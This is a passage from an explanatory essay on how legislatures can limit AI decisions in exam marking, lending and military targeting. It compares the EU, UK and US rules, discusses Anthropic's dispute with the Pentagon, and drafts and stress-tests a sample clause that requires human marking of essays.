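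Some civilians will be more exposed to the remaining errors than others. Software that looks for people who contact fighters may flag the fighters' relatives, doctors and landlords. If every unit uses the same list, one unit may spare a man and another may still target him, much as a borrower can face the same wrong credit score at every bank. An officer who clears someone must therefore be able to remove him from the list for every unit.

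Contestability is almost impossible before a strike, since an army can't warn a real fighter that it plans to attack him. Investigators can review strikes afterwards if the army keeps the data, the software's output and the name of the officer who approved the target. Families may then get an explanation or compensation, and the army may correct an error before it causes another death.

An officer who reviews targets needs the same things as a bank's reviewer, including the authority to reject a target. A commander who demands a fixed number of targets a day takes away that authority in practice. In exercises, armies can put known civilians on the target lists and count how many the officers approve.

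The arms-race check gives the strongest reason for a shared rule, but it also raises the most doubt about whether such a rule would hold. In its doctrine, the Pentagon cites its adversaries' progress as a reason for autonomy, and in September 2026 the United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports. Rival armies resemble the two banks in the payoff example, except that no regulator can fine them. Compliance would also be harder to verify than with missiles, which inspectors can count, because a software update could turn a remotely operated drone into an autonomous one overnight. Restraint is easier to sustain where a weapon also endangers its owner, as an automatic nuclear launch system would.

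| Use | Position on the present evidence |
|---|---|
| Software warns that a target is near a hospital | Allow, but don't treat silence as proof that the area is safe |
| Software searches video for vehicles | Allow, with a person approving each target |
| Software suggests people as targets | Bar its output from being sufficient for nomination; require separate evidence and a named officer's judgement |
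| A drone follows a vehicle that its operator chose | Allow within a short time and a small area, with no switch to another target |
| A ship's defences fire at incoming missiles | Allow under supervision, with tighter limits near other aircraft |
| A weapon selects and attacks people | Bar |
| Software decides to launch a nuclear weapon | Bar |

An army that accepted these limits when its enemy didn't would give up some speed. It would lose little by barring automatic nuclear launch or requiring separate evidence before adding a person to a target list, but more by barring weapons that select people, particularly where jamming cuts operators off from the weapons. Agreement from rivals therefore matters most for that last restriction.

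## Choosing and drafting the rule

A legislature that wants to limit what AI decides can choose from at least six instruments. They differ in what they forbid and in who can enforce them.

| Instrument | What it forbids | Who enforces it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright prohibition | A defined use, whatever the safeguards | A regulator | The definition misses close substitutes or catches useful tools |
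| Ban on sole decisions | An outcome that no person has judged | A regulator, or the loser in court | Someone signs without judging |
| Duties on permitted uses | Using a listed system without tests, records and oversight | A regulator | The paperwork is complete but reviewers catch nothing |
| Right to a human decision | Turning down a person's request for a human | The loser, one case at a time | Few people ask |
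| Moratorium | A use, until a set date or finding | A regulator | Time passes and nobody learns anything |
| Supplier's contract terms | Whatever the supplier rules out | The supplier | The customer buys elsewhere, or the supplier changes its terms |

### Outright prohibitions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has forbidden some uses of AI since February 2025. For example, schools and employers may not use software to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A breach can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

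None of these bans stops software from marking an exam, refusing a loan or choosing a military target. The Act lists exams and credit as high-risk but permitted uses, and it does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. The closest ban covers predictions that someone will commit a crime, but only if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. The supplier of a bail program that also considers the current charge could argue that the ban doesn't apply. The AI Now Institute's proposal to bar all military uses avoids arguments over the word "solely", but it would also ban the software that warns of a nearby hospital.

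A bright-line rule suits a field where most proposed uses are harmful. Suppose exam boards propose 50 uses of AI, 45 harmful and five helpful, and a regulator who examines each one judges 80% of each kind correctly. She would approve nine harmful uses and four helpful ones. Banning all 50 would prevent those nine but lose the four. If 45 of the 50 were helpful instead, she would approve 36 helpful uses and one harmful one, so a ban would lose far more. It could still be right if that one harmful use were catastrophic, as an automatic nuclear launch system would be.

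### Bans on sole decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR bars automated systems from making seriously harmful decisions on their own, unless a contract, explicit consent or a law justifies them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening this rule in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission wanted to replace the individual's right not to be subject to such decisions with a statement that companies may make them under certain conditions. It also wanted to widen the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract, so that a company could use it even if an employee could have made the decision.

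The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council, rejected the first change but not the second. In March 2026, *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomed a first compromise that had dropped the weakening of Article 22. An April note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), brought back the contract change. It kept the prohibition but explained that an automated decision can count as necessary even if there are other ways to make it. The draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), added that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

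For loans, the contract change matters more than the one the member states rejected. A bank has to assess a borrower before lending to her, but a loan officer could do that. European data-protection regulators have interpreted "necessary" narrowly, so the bank can't easily rely on the contract exception to use software instead. Under the May wording, the bank could let software refuse the plumber a loan without her consent, and she could only ask for a person to review the refusal afterwards. Article 22 would then give most borrowers a right of appeal instead of protecting them from decisions made by software alone.

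The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither the summary by SCL, a British society for technology law, nor Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists a change to Article 22. This suggests the Council did not restore the Commission's version, but a summary could easily omit one sentence about contracts, so a bank should check the adopted wording. According to SCL, talks can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position. In June, MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that a draft by two of the Parliament's committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions. The existing Article 22 applies until the new law takes effect.

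The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the general ban on solely automated decisions only for significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other data, software may refuse a loan on its own if the bank tells the borrower, lets her respond and gives her a way to reach a person and contest the result. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so an employee's signature alone should not exempt it from these rules.

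California's law of September 2026 instead deals only with employers who fire people on the basis of AI alone. Firing is a sensible place to require human judgement, because a manager usually knows things about a worker that aren't in the software's data, such as why she missed her targets in March. But an employer could still have a manager sign each dismissal without reading the file.

### Duties on permitted uses

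The AI Act allows software to decide admissions, mark students' work and score borrowers if suppliers and users meet certain duties. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override it and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

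A bank could do all this and still have a reviewer who misses every error, because Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share that she must catch. A legislature could fix that by requiring the bank to test its reviewers with planted errors and publish the results.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 29 June, the Council adopted a law that changed the dates, according to Digital Policy Alert. The duties for exams and credit now start on 2 December 2027. The deal behind the law also set a date for people's right to know that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

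A late postponement rewards companies that didn't prepare. If a bank spent €500,000 to be ready by August and its rival spent nothing, the rival gets to keep that money for another 16 months. Both banks may expect another delay and put off the work. A legislature that wants companies to believe its start date could charge a fee for each month of extra time, or start with the cheapest duties, such as keeping records, so that at least some of the law applies on time.

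Colorado's AI Act shows how a law can cover more than decisions made by AI alone. As passed in 2024, it applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about loans, jobs or education. It required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and gave people who were refused a chance to correct their data and appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so a refused borrower couldn't sue under it. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. A lender in Colorado should check the current text rather than rely on the 2024 version.

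### A right to a human decision

*The right to human decision* describes three versions of this right. People could appeal an AI decision to a human reviewer, they could opt out of AI beforehand, or AI could be barred from making certain decisions at all. The paper lists the African Union, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed such a right. Many governments have done so in ethics guidelines, which someone refused a loan can't normally enforce in court.

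The right to a reviewer helps only people who use it. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 borrowers. If 20 of them ask for a review and the reviewer corrects half of those cases, 90 wrongful refusals remain. The right also costs the bank little, because it has to review only the cases in which borrowers ask.

An opt-out can prevent a mistake instead of correcting it. It would suit the plumber if she knew that her file was wrong and wanted to explain the error to a person. But if the software answers in a minute and a loan officer takes six weeks, few borrowers can wait for the loan officer. A law that creates an opt-out should therefore limit the extra wait.

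Letting candidates opt out of software marking would be unfair in an entrance test. Suppose the software takes two marks off essays written in an unusual style, while human examiners don't. Candidates with that style whose coaches know this will ask for a human examiner. Others with the same style will lose two marks, and some will lose their places to better-advised candidates. Everyone competing for the same places should have the same kind of marker.

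Barring machines from a decision avoids that problem, but the law must then define what counts as a human decision. *The right to human decision* warns that the line between human and AI decisions is not always clear. An examiner who reads an essay after seeing the software's mark may believe that her own mark is independent when it isn't.

### Moratoria

A moratorium is useful if someone can collect the missing evidence before it ends. In 2020, after one district had installed facial recognition, New York State suspended biometric identification in schools and ordered a study. The suspension could not end until the state's education commissioner acted. In 2023, after the study, she banned facial recognition in schools but let them decide whether to use other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers.

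The number of cases available determines how long a moratorium needs to be. Suppose examiners give seriously wrong marks to 3% of essays and software to 2%. In a trial with 1,000 essays, examiners would make about 30 serious mistakes and the software about 20, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 essays, a gap of about 300 to 200 would be convincing. If the exam board can afford to test only 500 essays a year, a two-year moratorium will probably end before the trial can show which is better.

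### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers can restrict the use of a system before any law does. Anthropic, the US maker of the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

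After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* explains that this label, usually associated with foreign adversaries, bars defence contractors from using the company's technology in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military, not a private company, must make operational decisions, and described the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. Anthropic also claimed that the Pentagon was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

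The Pentagon worried that a supplier might stop its systems from doing what the military considered lawful and necessary. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so a commander might find out during an operation that the model won't do a task she had planned for. Supporters of the Pentagon can also argue that elected officials answer to voters for how the armed forces fight, while a company's managers don't. Anthropic replied that it sought only two exceptions and stated both in advance. That addresses the worry about surprises well, but it is a weaker answer to the question of who should set the limits.

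In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, and struck down one of the designations. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

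On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor, and that the Pentagon had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that the law requires. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

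The case is a test of whether a supplier can hold a customer to a limit, and neither court had to decide whether AI may select people to kill. On present evidence, a supplier can't hold a government to a limit for long if the government has other suppliers. Anthropic's terms kept Claude out of two uses, but Anthropic lost its Pentagon business as a result, and the terms don't bind any other company. If four suppliers could each do the job, and each independently had a 70% chance of insisting on the same limit, the chance that all four would insist is only 24%.

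The limit on autonomous warfare was also narrow. It would not by itself stop an analyst from asking Claude to suggest people to target and an officer from approving nearly all of them. The family of someone killed by mistake could not enforce the contract either, because they were not a party to it.

Suppliers can also withdraw their own commitments. In February 2026, as the dispute with the Pentagon came to a head, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge concerned how the company builds models, not how customers use them, but it came under the same pressure as a promise by one of the two banks to keep its loan officers, because rivals could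 carry on if the company paused alone.

A legislature that agrees with a supplier's limit on how its AI model is used should apply that limit to the customer. For example, a US Senate committee's draft on human supervision of autonomous weapons would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

### Writing a sample clause

The reason for a restriction should determine what kind of rule to use. A moratorium makes sense when the error rate is unknown but measurable. If a system is accurate but losers can't get its mistakes corrected, the rule needs to make the organisation keep records and reopen cases. If reviewers approve whatever the software suggests, the rule has to hide the suggestion until they have reached their own decision. In an arms race, the rule needs to bind every competitor.

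The sample clause below covers essays in an entrance test for a fixed number of university places. The evidence for AI marking of such essays is weak, and appeals can't reveal marks that are too high. Ofqual's rule against using AI as the sole marker addresses the same problem, but a drafter also has to decide what counts as marking by a person.

The clause that defines which decisions the rule covers should describe the result that matters to the candidate, such as a grade. A clause about "AI" would miss the statistical formula that set A-level grades in 2020, and so would a clause about marking essays, because pupils wrote no essays that summer.

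> 1\. This rule covers every essay mark that a university uses to fill a fixed number of places, and every grade that an exam board awards in place of such a mark.

**The barred role.** Many laws require "meaningful" human involvement, which is hard to prove or disprove. The order of events is easier to check. If an examiner records her mark before she sees the software's, she has at least not copied it.

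> 2\. A board must not award a mark or grade unless an examiner has read the candidate's whole essay and recorded her own mark before seeing any automated output about it. "Automated output" includes the result of any software or formula that assesses or ranks candidates or their work.

It is better to set the stakes threshold by what the candidate could lose than by how much an essay counts toward the total. If two candidates are one mark apart at the cut-off, an essay worth 5% can decide which of them gets in, yet a rule that exempted essays worth less than, say, 10% would not cover it.

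> 3\. The rule applies if a lower mark could make a candidate lose a place that she could not compete for again within six months.

This leaves out practice tests, and tests that candidates can soon retake.

**Exceptions.** The clause should allow software to check human marks for mistakes, which it does usefully. It should not have an exception for emergencies. The government turned to a formula in 2020 because of an emergency, and an exam board could call a budget crisis an emergency too.

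> 4\. A board may use software to select marked essays for a second reading. The second examiner must record her own mark before seeing any earlier one. Only the legislature may suspend this rule.

**Evidence of compliance.** An inspector can't tell from the final marks alone who produced them. She also needs the time of each mark and a way to test the examiners.

> 5\. For three years, the board must keep each essay, each mark with its time and the examiner's name, and all automated output. Inspectors may add essays with known marks to any examiner's work, and the board must remove them before it issues results.

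The fine for breaking the rule should grow with the number of essays marked by software, because the saving does. An exam board that pays examiners €5 an essay saves €1 million if software marks 200,000 essays instead. If inspectors detect one breach in four, a fine of €4 million only cancels the board's expected gain. The penalty clause should also help the candidates, who gain nothing from a fine.

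> 6\. A board that breaks this rule must pay a fine of at least five times what it saved. It must also have examiners re-mark the affected essays and pay for an extra place for each candidate who would otherwise have won one.

The rule should continue past its review date unless the legislature ends it, because human marking is expensive to restore once a board has dismissed its examiners. It should also state its purpose, so that a later legislature can judge whether the reason for it still holds.

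> 7\. The purpose of this rule is to give each candidate a mark that an examiner can explain and defend. By March 2030, the regulator must publish a comparison of examiners and software that covers their errors, which candidates those errors affect, and how many planted mistakes the appeals process corrects. The rule remains in force until the legislature repeals it.

### Testing the clause on an examiner who only signs

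Suppose an exam board shows its examiners the software's marks and pays them to confirm each one. The board's records can show whether examiners are confirming marks too quickly to have read the essays. An examiner who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes for a 1,000-word essay, so she can read at most 120 in an eight-hour day. If the records show that she confirmed 480 marks in a day, she can't have read every essay in full.

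A more careful board might tell its examiners to wait four minutes before confirming each mark. The inspector can respond by planting 40 essays that the software misjudges by at least five marks. An examiner who reads the essays should usually come close to the known marks. If she gives the software's mark on 35 of the 40, she is almost certainly copying it. The inspector has to run the software herself to choose these essays, so the regulator should make sure that part 5 of the clause gives her access to it.

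This test shows only whether examiners follow the software. An examiner could obey the clause and still mark badly, for example because she is tired. The board has to check for bad marking with planted essays of its own, as it would if no software were involved.

### Testing it on a score with a new name

If a supplier called its mark a "readability index" and showed it to examiners beside the essay, Part 2 would still cover it, because the index is automated output about the essay. Because the clause depends on what the examiner saw and when, the board also couldn't use SCHUFA's failed argument that the score's producer decides nothing.

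A cleverer board could avoid showing a score at all. Its software might send the 300 essays it rates lowest to a separate group of examiners, who would soon learn what kind of essays they get. They would see no output, but they would expect weak work and might mark it harshly. The clause as drafted doesn't clearly forbid this, so it needs another sentence in part 2:

> The board must assign essays to examiners at random.

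A board may want its most experienced examiners to handle unusual answers, which random assignment doesn't guarantee. The board can still send those essays for a second reading under part 4.

### Testing it on software that outperforms examiners

Suppose examiners wrongly pass or fail 50 of every 1,000 essays, and new software wrongly passes or fails only 20. Banning the software from every role would mean 30 more mistakes per 1,000 essays than letting it decide. The sample clause would add fewer mistakes, because the board could still use the software to check its examiners.

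If the examiner and the software make mistakes independently, they both get the same essay wrong about once in 1,000. They disagree on 68 essays, of which the software is right about 49. A second examiner then reads those 68. If she gets 60 right, eight mistakes remain, plus the one that the first examiner and the software both made. That makes nine, compared with 20 if the software decided alone. If she gets only 40 right, 29 mistakes remain, so the clause adds nine mistakes compared with letting the software decide.

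The regulator's comparison would show which of these is happening. In the second case, the board should first try to improve its second readings, perhaps by choosing better examiners. If that fails, the legislature has to decide how much an examiner's judgement is worth. A legislator who thinks only accuracy matters should vote to repeal the rule, once the comparison shows that the remaining errors don't fall mainly on one group and that candidates can get them corrected. One who thinks candidates should have an examiner who answers for their marks can vote to keep it, but should admit that nine more candidates in every 1,000 will get the wrong result.

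If part 7 had justified the rule by examiners' greater accuracy, that justification would have failed as soon as the new software arrived. If it had stated no purpose, boards and examiners could each have claimed that the legislature agreed with them.

### Changing the clause for loans and targeting

The parts of the clause stay the same for other decisions, but most of their contents change.

| Part | Refusing a loan | Putting a person on a target list |
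|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | Refusals and higher interest rates | Proposing a human being for attack |
| Role barred | Refusal by software alone near the cut-off, on a thin file or after the applicant disputes a fact | A listing that rests on software's output without separate evidence and a named officer's judgement |
| Stakes threshold | Loans above a set amount, and all home loans | None, because any mistake can kill |
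| Exceptions | Approvals | None for people; separate rules for defence against incoming missiles |
| Evidence of compliance | Planted files with known errors | Known civilians on the lists used in exercises; secret records open to an independent inspector |
| Penalty | A new decision for the applicant, and a fine tied to the saving | Loss of the authority to approve targets, and prosecution where the law allows it |
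| Review date | Lapses after a few years unless renewed | Continues until the legislature repeals it |

Whether the person judges before seeing the software's score matters less for loans than for essays. An examiner has the whole essay in front of her, so she can judge it without help. A loan officer who reads only the file the software scored is unlikely to improve on the score, even if she hasn't seen it. The loan version of the rule should therefore require her to check a disputed fact against a source outside the file, such as a court record. In the plumber's case, the court record would show that the bankruptcy belongs to someone else.

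The loan version should lapse because software outperformed underwriters in the best available experiment, and a lender can measure how many borrowers repay. An army often can't learn whether the people it killed were fighters. If the targeting version lapsed after a few years, the legislature might have no better evidence than when it passed the rule, and commanders would be free to use the software anyway.
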